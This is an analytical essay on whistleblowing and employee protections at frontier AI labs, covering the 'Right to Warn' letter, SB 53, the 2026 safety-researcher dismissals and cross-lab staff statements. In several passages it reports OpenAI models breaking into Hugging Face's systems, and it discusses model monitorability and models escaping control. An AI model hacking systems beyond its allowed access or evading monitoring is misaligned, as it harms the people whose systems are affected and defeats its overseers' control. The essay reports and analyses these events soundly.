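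Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed. Piper then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that let OpenAI cancel former employees' equity units or make them almost impossible to sell by barring their owners from tender offers. In two cases Piper reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer.

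On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. It also released them from their non-disparagement terms, except where those terms were mutual.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's choice

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign. The New York Times later put his equity at about $1.7 million, and he said it was about 85% of his family's wealth, which implies that the family would have had about $300,000 without it.

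If V is the value of the units and q is the chance that the company takes them, then

expected cost of refusing = q × V.

Suppose he thought there was a 50% chance that OpenAI would cancel his units. Refusing would then cost him $850,000 on average, so it made sense only if he valued the freedom to criticise OpenAI at more than that. Most people would need to value that freedom even more highly, because losing 85% of a family's savings hurts more than twice as much as losing half that amount.

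Kokotajlo was risking $1.7 million for surprisingly little, the right to say that he had lost confidence in OpenAI. A separate confidentiality agreement still bound him, so he could state his opinions and repeat public facts, but he could not describe what he had seen inside the company. OpenAI's promise in May removed the threat, so he appears to have kept both his units and the right to speak.

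The threat to cancel departing employees' units could do harm even if, as Altman said, OpenAI never carried it out. Suppose 100 people leave a lab, 20 of them have serious worries, and 18 of those sign an agreement not to criticize it. The public hears from two critics and may conclude that the other 98 were satisfied. OpenAI made this mistake more likely by keeping the agreement secret, because outsiders didn't know they had reason to discount the silence.

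### Who signed the letter

Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on June 4, 2024. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name and six anonymously. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

All four signers who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of a frontier lab who signed by name. Seven months earlier, nearly all of OpenAI's staff had signed the letter demanding Altman's return, but that letter protected the value of their shares, while signing the right-to-warn letter could only cost them money. The small number of signers is therefore weak evidence that few people at OpenAI shared their concerns.

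The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The companies had only weak obligations to share what they knew with governments and none to share it with the public. Until governments supervise the companies effectively, the signers wrote, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account.

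### The four principles

The signers asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
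3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should try it first.

William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, explains its reasoning in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He distinguishes trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy a system, from the much larger body of information that a company has not published. If managers say in meetings that they don't care whether their system makes fair decisions, their remarks are confidential but useless to a rival. Under the third principle, an employee could tell the public about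 them. The first principle covers only opinions and public facts, so it would have protected Kokotajlo's criticism but not a description of a failed safety test.

Saunders also explained why a company hotline may not be enough. He gave an example of bad practice in which the hotline goes to a single board member, who can identify the caller and suppress anything embarrassing. He wanted reports to go to the whole board and a technically competent outsider at the same time, so that no one person could suppress them.

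The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because someone has to decide when the other processes have failed. In Saunders' example, a company has 30 days to say how it will address a concern, and an employee who hears nothing may then go to a reporter and reveal as little as possible. The rule works well if the company doesn't respond, but it doesn't cover a company that replies on day 29 that it has looked into the matter and disagrees. If employees could publish whenever an answer didn't satisfy them, they could override the company's secrecy, but they would have no protection if they had to accept any answer.

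Kristian Hammond, who directs a centre for machine intelligence safety at Northwestern University, objected that the signers focused on legal protections and neglected AI's effects on society. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* also examined what they omitted. Without an example of a suppressed warning, readers could not judge how urgent the problem was, though the signers could hardly reveal confidential facts in a letter asking for permission to do so.

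Platformer described a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter in which a company hires idealistic people to build safeguards, then loses interest and cuts their funding, and those employees speak out. If AI labs follow this pattern, staff will mostly use a right to warn after they have lost the argument inside the company.

### Which companies adopted them

No frontier lab appears to have adopted all four principles as written. The first is the most widely adopted. OpenAI had accepted most of it before the letter came out, and CNBC reported later in June that the company would let former employees join tender offers on the same terms as current ones. This answered a question Saunders had raised about whether OpenAI's critics would ever be able to sell their equity.

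OpenAI responded to the letter's second principle by pointing to its anonymous hotline. The signers had asked for more than a company-run hotline, since they also wanted reports to reach regulators and independent experts. In July 2024, Senator Schatz's office published a letter from a group of senators asking OpenAI to describe its whistleblower channels and "to whom those channels report". Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan also wrote to Altman, reminding him that he had told the Senate regulation was essential. OpenAI later published its policy on raising concerns.

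Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. That October, Anthropic added a similar promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy and gave staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. Anthropic adopted the letter's first principle for safety matters but only part of the second, because the reports go to people inside the company.

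Google's record is weaker. DeepMind began to reconsider clauses like Liguori's more than two years after OpenAI dropped its own.

OpenAI and Anthropic staff have had something like the third principle's protection in practice, at least for opinions. The fourth principle would require a company to promise in advance not to punish some leaks, and none seems to have done so.

### Why ordinary whistleblower law fits badly

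Most American employers can dismiss people for almost any reason. Whistleblower laws create exceptions, usually for reports of illegal conduct. For example, a 2002 federal law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, and California's general whistleblower law protects people who report violations of a statute or regulation.

Suppose an engineer learns that a lab has started using a powerful new model internally after skipping half of its planned safety tests. If no law requires the tests, the engineer has nothing illegal to report, and the lab may be free to fire the engineer for telling a regulator. The engineer might be better protected if the lab had told investors that it completed the tests, because the report would then concern fraud. Legal protection would depend more on what the lab told investors than on how dangerous the model is.

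Legislators can solve this by protecting employees who report serious danger, whether or not it is illegal. They can also require companies to take precautions, so that failing to take them becomes illegal and ordinary whistleblower protections apply.

Confidentiality agreements also cause a problem because employees may not know which reports the law allows. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. They said the company required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive any reward for doing so. Such terms are generally unenforceable, but they can be almost as effective as enforceable ones because employees who don't know this may stay silent.

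### The current protections

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Federal legislators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has explicitly covered breaches of the EU AI Act since August 2026.

| | Who is covered | Which dangers | Who may receive the report | Remedies |
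|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate | Court orders against retaliation; legal fees |
| Federal bill (not law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, and failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal regulators, the attorney general, Congress and managers | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
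| EU directive and AI Act | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and others with a work connection | Breaches of EU law, including duties to assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models | The company, public authorities and, in limited circumstances, the public | Set by each country; the employer must usually prove that it did not retaliate |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Large developers must also follow the safety framework they publish, so failing to follow it can be a breach of the act that staff may report. They must provide an anonymous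 internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

The act has considerable limits. Its definition of a covered employee may exclude contractors, as well as engineers who train models but have no responsibility for safety. It does not protect someone who goes to a journalist or an independent evaluator. But if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must meet the demanding standard of proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

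The federal bill would fill many of these gaps, but neither chamber of Congress is known to have passed it. If it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In October 2026, 20 House Democrats were still asking Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers, which they would have had less reason to do if federal law clearly forbade such dismissals.

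European law comes closest to the letter's fourth principle, because it lets people go public when the authorities fail to act in time or when the danger is imminent or obvious. But most staff at American labs work in California, and it is far from clear that the directive would help them against an American employer. Britain, where much of DeepMind works, protects reports that somebody's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if nobody has broken a law. An agreement cannot take that protection away, so a lifetime ban like Liguori's would not have prevented a qualifying report. It could still have stopped her from criticising military contracts that she thought were wrong but that did not meet the legal test.

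### Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic

Coxon resigned two months before his stock options would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). Unlike Kokotajlo, who had risked equity he had already earned, Coxon lost unvested equity, as employees ordinarily do when they resign. No whistleblower law would have protected it. He could easily have waited two months, so his sacrifice is good evidence that he believed what he said, though not that he was right.

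He announced his resignation in seven posts on X on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reports that the posts had 169 million views by September 13, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's when he left OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report published by MPR News, says he also worried that people underestimate what AI can do.

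Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Other colleagues called the posts "broadly accurate", paddo wrote. Dario Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", shortly before he published his plan for slowing the field.

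These replies are unusually strong support for a whistleblower, because people normally gain nothing by agreeing that their own employer is endangering the public. Hubinger also knows more than almost anyone about Anthropic's progress on alignment. But he and Coxon were judging publicly known risks, and neither revealed a hidden test result or a broken rule. Although their agreement shows that the concern was common among insiders, it does not give outsiders a way to check whether the concern is justified.

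There is no public sign that Anthropic punished the colleagues who supported Coxon. This suggests the company was following the letter's first principle and the part of the third that concerns opinions. It had little to lose, since its chief executive largely agreed with these colleagues. A better test would be how the company treated a safety researcher who wanted to publish an unflattering internal finding just before a major release.

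The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon's resignation with uniting three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate behind one bill. By early October he had also repeated his warning in testimony, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). His resignation probably sped up the senators' response more than it caused it, since the incidents at Hugging Face and elsewhere had already put AI safety on the political agenda.

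### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Three OpenAI employees spoke just as freely that week. On September 10 Mikita Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day Tomek Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. Jasmine Wang wrote about the danger of rushing towards AI that improves itself. On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed all three, and the Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026) then collected their posts.

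Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in July. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently. Balesni was also trying to get several companies to agree to preserve monitorability, the ability to follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes as it works. Wang helped lead the work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

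OpenAI said on October 1 that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It gave no details.

#### The researchers' letter

On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (2026), they denied that they had gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still working out its rules, and that Korbak had tried to follow the rules as they stood at the time. Balesni said he had checked with his managers, had believed that senior people supported his work, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

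Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but IT failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared in her own inbox, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She said she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

They also denied leaking information for a September article in The Information about techniques that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They argued that they had no reason to do so, because the article had harmed their own efforts to reach an agreement between companies. They had heard a rumour about a board-level memo that someone had shared, but OpenAI had never raised it with them.

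Much of the letter concerned their colleagues still at OpenAI. If the company could dismiss people for conduct that had been normal a month earlier, they wrote, everyone else would have to guess what was allowed. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise of employee-like access for outside evaluators, to avoid making its models harder to monitor, and to set clear written rules for working with outside safety organisations.

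#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach of trust went "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" (Welborn, 2026, *OpenAI Says Three Fired Safety Researchers Got The Boot*). It added that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns and never has.

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

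OpenAI has a serious case for strict rules. A frontier lab's methods are worth billions of dollars and might help a hostile government, so it cannot let each employee decide which outsiders may see them. OpenAI may also have good reasons to withhold the details, such as the privacy of the people involved or the risk of a lawsuit.

#### What is agreed and what is disputed

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three after an investigation into how they handled information, but they dispute nearly everything that would show whether the decision was fair.

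| Question | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did they break the rules? | They followed the rules and norms of the time, some of which were still changing | They violated clear policies several times |
| Did contact with METR play a part? | Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally, that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR | It did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Fortune |
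| Did confidential information leave the company improperly? | They never shared it with outsiders | They mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures |
| Did Wang misuse an executive's email? | She opened one message by accident and reported it | It has published no account of this |
| What was the motive? | Balesni says they were dismissed for putting safety before the company's short-term interests | A breach of trust, unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out |

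OpenAI's position on METR is unclear. An AFP report in The Straits Times on October 2 said the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. That is closer to Korbak's account than to what OpenAI told Fortune a week later.

Korbak could hardly have done his job without showing METR some unpublished information, so the disagreement about "confidential information" may be about what OpenAI had authorised. That depends on his instructions and the terms of METR's access.

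The researchers' account includes details that OpenAI could disprove, such as Wang's request to the IT department and Balesni's conversations with his managers. This counts slightly in their favour, because people who are lying tend to avoid claims that their opponent can check. But the researchers were defending their reputations and may have left out whatever looked worst. OpenAI claims that the breach went further than the letter described, but nobody can test that claim until OpenAI says what else the researchers did.

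OpenAI probably did not dismiss the three researchers for their public statements alone. The researchers' own letter says that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition about pacing AI development, and OpenAI did not dismiss them all. Unlike most of the signers, the three had close contact with outside safety groups. That contact could have led to a real breach, or made executives suspicious of people who had done nothing wrong.

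OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024 with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team. After a security incident, he sent the board a memo he had written warning that the company was not protecting its secrets well enough against espionage, particularly from China. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024) summarises his account, in which OpenAI gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board and later asked him about his team's loyalty before dismissing him. He said the company's stated reason for the dismissal was that he had shared a document with outside researchers for feedback. OpenAI disputed his account. In both cases, the employees thought they were punished for their criticism, while the company cited a disclosure to outsiders.

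### What has emerged since

On October 29, the 20 House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas, asked OpenAI to explain by November 13 what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. Constantin (2026) describes this detail, which comes from the Democrats' letter and earlier reports, in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*.

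Disappearing messages are weak evidence of wrongdoing. Many people in the industry use them as a routine precaution, and Sutskever sent his memo about Altman to OpenAI's directors in a disappearing email. But their deletion removes evidence that might have supported either side, and a company that has found one breach will suspect that the missing messages contained others. An employer that inspects personal phones also gives every other employee a reason to avoid even harmless conversations with outside safety researchers.

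The House Democrats also wrote, citing the New York Times, that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face incident, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for OpenAI to ship the models on time. If this account is accurate, the warning failed even though the employees were free to give it. An anonymous channel to the board might have helped by bypassing the managers responsible for the schedule.

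As of early December, no court or regulator was known to have ruled on the dismissals. SB 53 might help the researchers only in part. They are probably covered employees, and the act protects warnings about catastrophic risks to their managers, but they would have to show that such a warning contributed to their dismissal. Conversations with METR or Redwood would not count, because neither organisation is on the act's list of recipients. In the 2024 letter, the signers had asked companies to let staff talk to "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise", which describes METR fairly well. California adopted much of their case for protecting warnings to the government, but it did not extend that protection to warnings to independent organisations, which are at the centre of this dispute.

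### What the letter changed

The letter probably had less effect on contracts than Piper's reporting did. Under pressure from the press and its own staff, OpenAI had abandoned its threat to vested equity 12 days before the letter appeared. But the signers used OpenAI's embarrassment to set a standard they could apply to other companies, and Anthropic's promises later that summer and autumn met part of it.

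The letter plausibly influenced legislation, but its effect is hard to separate from other causes. California legislators were already considering whistleblower protections in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. SB 53, which followed in 2025, began largely as a whistleblower bill. The letter explained clearly to legislators why protecting only reports of illegal conduct was not enough, and SB 53 and the federal bill both cover some dangers that no other law forbids. Neither would protect someone who discloses confidential information publicly.

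The most visible change has been in behaviour. Every current OpenAI employee who signed the letter in June 2024 did so anonymously, but in September 2026 OpenAI staff said under their own names that AI might kill everyone. The letter may have helped make this normal, but so did a series of accidents that made such fears easier to voice, and a job market in which the best researchers could easily find new work. The October dismissals could reverse the change even if they were justified, because colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell how to avoid being dismissed themselves.

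OpenAI could measure whether the dismissals frightened staff. They probably did if the number of concerns raised through its internal channels fell sharply after October 1 but the number of incidents did not. An outside firm could also survey employees on whether they knew which contacts with evaluators the company allowed.

### Guarding secrets without silencing warnings

Saunders' distinction between trade secrets and other confidential information is a good starting point. A company could list the material that employees must never share, such as model parameters, training methods and the details of unpatched security flaws. It could then let staff discuss most other information with approved outsiders when it bears on safety. Disclosing a missed test or an ignored warning can badly embarrass a company without helping anyone copy its model.

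Safety findings cannot always be separated from trade secrets. To explain why a new model is harder to monitor, a researcher may have to describe how the company trained it, which a rival would like to know. In such cases, who receives the information matters more than what kind of information it is. An evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement and has no competing product can hear the whole problem, then tell the public that it is serious without revealing the training method.

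For this to work, staff need to know in advance which outsiders are approved, what they can share with them and which channel to use. Managers should have to answer requests to share anything else within a few days, because an urgent warning could otherwise wait for weeks. Staff who follow the rules in good faith should be safe even if the company later regrets what they shared. A company could reasonably ban disappearing messages for these exchanges, since a record would protect honest employees as well as the employer.

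Companies will sometimes have to dismiss a safety researcher for a real breach. They could give the reasons in writing and let someone outside the management chain, such as an independent director or a retired judge, review the evidence before the dismissal takes effect. That person could tell the remaining staff whether the dismissal was connected to a warning, without revealing the secret. OpenAI's safety committee, which Zico Kolter chairs from outside the commercial board, could do this. The three researchers sent their letter to that committee after they had lost their jobs. Holding a hearing there first would have taken OpenAI a few days.

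## Staff acting across companies in 2026

Before OpenAI dismissed him in October, Mikita Balesni was trying to get rival labs to jointly promise to keep their models' reasoning readable. A lab that makes such a promise alone may lose ground to competitors that don't, so its managers have a reason to refuse when staff ask for one. In 2026, employees of several labs tried to remove that reason by making the same demand at the same time.

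### Support for Anthropic against the Pentagon

In late February, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* quotes the letter's demand that the leaders of both companies "put aside their differences and stand together". The signers wanted the leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

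The letter's signers also explained why acting together should help. In a passage that the blogger Reece (2026) posted, they wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". They thought this could work only if employees did not know where their counterparts stood.

The letter had just over 200 signatures on February 27, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget later counted more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) put the total at nearly 900 by March 10, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put it at nearly 1,000.

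OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on February 27, so many of these people, perhaps most, signed after one of the two companies had given in. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal. Google reached its agreement two months after OpenAI. The leaders did not put aside their differences either. Nolan reported that Dario Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and that Sam Altman appeared to accuse Anthropic of abandoning democratic norms.

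On March 9, hours after Anthropic sued the government, Google and OpenAI employees filed an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders offer arguments to a court. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* reported 37 signers, including Jeff Dean. The signers argued that punishing Anthropic would damage America's "industrial and scientific competitiveness" (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*).

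The brief deserved some weight because its signers' employers stood to gain customers if the government shut Anthropic out. But the signers also had an interest in stopping the government from treating their own companies the same way. The courts later split, so the brief did not help win a clear victory.

### How joint action can make a concession cheaper

The earlier example of a threat to leave shows what staff could gain by acting across companies. Postponing a release would have cost the lab $150 million, and it refused because staff deciding individually threatened only $60 million of expected damage. Suppose $100 million of that cost comes from customers who would switch to a rival during the delay. If the rivals delay their releases too, those customers have little reason to switch, and the cost of conceding falls to $50 million.

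| What rivals do (invented numbers) | Cost of conceding | Expected damage from refusing | The lab's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release on schedule | $150 million | $60 million | Refuse |
| Delay as well | $50 million | $60 million | Concede |

The staff's threat is the same in both rows. Each lab would concede if it expected the others to, and refuse if it expected them to refuse. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and its outcome can change when labs learn each other's intentions. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by going ahead whatever its rivals do, so learning their intentions does not change its decision.

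The signers of the February letter assumed that Google and OpenAI were in something like an assurance game, but the Pentagon dispute looks more like a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's managers knew Anthropic's position because Anthropic had refused in public, and its refusal left a gap on the military's classified networks that a competitor could fill. Each company's managers also learned from the letter what the other's staff wanted, which is much less useful than knowing what the other's managers would do. Only a binding agreement between the companies, or a rule that applied to all of them, could have removed the reward for signing a Pentagon deal first.

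### What Pacing the Frontier asked for

The next large joint effort, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was a statement by employees of several frontier labs asking for help with such a rule. It appeared on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The statement warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. Its signers believed that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

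They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement names no tools. One might be a way for a country to check how much computing power another country's labs are using to train models, since neither could otherwise trust the other's promise to slow down.

The signers wanted the government to make sure that slowing down would be possible later, as Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. The word "pacing" came from Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, according to Korbak and colleagues.

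### Who signed

The statement had 1,134 signatures when it appeared and 1,171 on its website the next day. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 that day, the highest exact figure on record, so over 90% of the people in that count had signed before publication. In October, Curi still wrote of "more than 1,000". An employee worried about standing out could join more than a thousand colleagues from the start and avoid the risk of being among the first names on an open letter.

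Many signers were very senior. The names and titles in the table come from the statement's website, and the companies' responses come from ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report.

| Company | Some of the senior signers | The company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann, co-founders | Endorsed the statement |
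| OpenAI | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer | Endorsed the statement |
| Google | Anca Dragan, vice president for AI safety and alignment; Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind | Did not immediately respond |
| Meta | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist; Dawn Song, vice president for AI research | Declined to comment |

John Schulman signed as chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Of the 20 people the website lists first, eight work at Anthropic and none at xAI. That list favours famous names, so it is a poor guide to how the other signatures divide between companies.

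The only public total for a single company is Korbak and colleagues' figure of 394 for OpenAI, about a third of Mowshowitz's count. Only 50 or 60 of the first 450 people to sign the February letter came from OpenAI. The comparison is rough, because more OpenAI employees may have signed that letter later and because the Hugging Face incident had since alarmed many people. Signing a statement that OpenAI endorsed was also much safer than asking the company to turn down a contract.

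### Pressure, agreement or a shared request

*Pacing the Frontier* asked employers for nothing. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the statement mostly recorded agreement between staff and their leaders rather than putting pressure on the companies. Anthropic's chief executive signed it. OpenAI told CNN that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government "alongside other labs", and Altman said in an interview on the day the statement appeared that the industry might have to pace AI development.

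Staff action came closer to pressure at Meta, whose chief scientist publicly took a position that the company would not discuss. According to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, Mark Zuckerberg was not among the lab leaders who supported Amodei's call to slow down in September. He may not oppose a slowdown, but if he does, his employees were publicly disagreeing with a chief executive whom nobody can outvote, and nothing suggests that they changed his mind.

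The signers' joint statement is best understood as a request to government. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", and a government rule would spare each lab the choice of whether to stop alone. Some signers also wanted their employers to do more. Schulman, for instance, hoped the labs would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

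Endorsing the idea requires very little of a company while the tools do not exist. White reported that by mid-September Anthropic had decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing. That decision fits awkwardly with the company's support for an international effort. The signatures could still put pressure on companies later. If Congress considered a law limiting the pace of training, OpenAI's lobbyists would find it harder to oppose with 394 of its employees on record in favour of the idea.

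### The September essay and the White House accord

Amodei published his first essay on slowing AI development about six weeks after he signed the statement. The Hugging Face incident, which he cited as a reason, is a more likely cause than the statement, which could hardly have changed his mind because he already agreed with it. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, a few days before the essay, may have affected its timing.

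The essay went further than the statement by calling on companies to start slowing down rather than prepare the means to do so. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported it, though Hassabis thought parts of the plan needed more work. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent evaluators but also wanted the benefits of AI to spread faster. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry accused American organisations of "fearmongering", which was discouraging for anyone who hoped for an international effort.

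In late September, six technology executives, including Greg Brockman of OpenAI, signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump on behalf of their companies. According to *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026), they promised to work with "independent auditors" and to make sure their AI tools did not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

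Those promises have little in common with the July statement, which was about the speed of automated AI research and called for an international effort. The terms Rozen reports cover auditing and hacking at American companies. The promise about hacking seems to be a response to the Hugging Face break-in and the similar incidents that followed. Those incidents would probably have pushed the White House and the companies towards some agreement even without the statement. The statement may have made the executives more comfortable signing the agreement, but there is no public evidence that it did.

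### Brockman's cancelled donation

The best-documented claim that researchers changed a lab's political conduct concerns the second $25 million that Brockman and his wife, Anna, had planned to give to Leading the Future. Stan reported that the group had expected the money in the first quarter of 2026, but it did not arrive in that quarter or the next.

On June 1 OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) to try to distance itself from the group. The post stressed that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity and that no outside group represented the company. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed the post for employees, according to Lovely. Ten days later Brockman told staff he had no plans to give more, but the public did not find out until the end of September.

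In July, it became public that seven OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a group created partly to counter Leading the Future, according to Fearn (2026) in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. This news came a month after Brockman's message, so it could not have prompted it. Guardrails Alliance attributed his reversal to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, but as a rival political group, it has an incentive to claim a victory.

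Earlier criticism from colleagues is a more plausible cause. Brockman wrote that he felt "terrible" about the group's effect on people at the company. That is fairly direct evidence, even if he was telling an unhappy audience what it wanted to hear. But he had other reasons to back away. In a May interview, he said he disagreed with some of the group's spending. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's policy work, also told reporters he disliked some of its activities, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The missed payment in the first quarter suggests that Brockman may have begun to hesitate well before June.

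Leading the Future kept operating without the money. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave it $50 million, and in October it was spending millions to influence at least 48 congressional races, Rozen reported.

Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also gave a combined total of more than $2 million to a political group that favours stricter AI safety rules, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). A related group spent heavily on Alex Bores, a New York candidate who supported such rules and lost to a fellow Democrat. Anthropic has given at least $40 million to an allied organisation, so its employees were adding to their employer's campaign. The seven OpenAI donors were funding opposition to their company president's campaign.

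### OpenAI's support for state bills

Staff also claim some credit for OpenAI's friendlier approach to state lawmakers, which included support for a transparency bill in Illinois. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that the company endorsed four California bills on September 9. Two set up independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. The other two protect children who use companion chatbots and require AI models to follow federal screening standards meant to prevent biological attacks.

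Researchers would not have needed much leverage to win OpenAI's support for SB 813, California's bill on independent assessments, because the support came late and committed the company to little. The legislature had already passed the bill, so the endorsement could affect only the governor's decision. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to certify organisations that can test frontier models, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it along with AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors.

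OpenAI says that its positions follow from advances in its technology. The timing partly supports this explanation, because the Hugging Face break-in came about seven weeks before the California endorsements. But OpenAI (2026) had already listed the safety, security and accountability of frontier models among its priorities in a policy agenda published on June 3, well before the break-in. The break-in may have led the company to move sooner in a direction it had already chosen.

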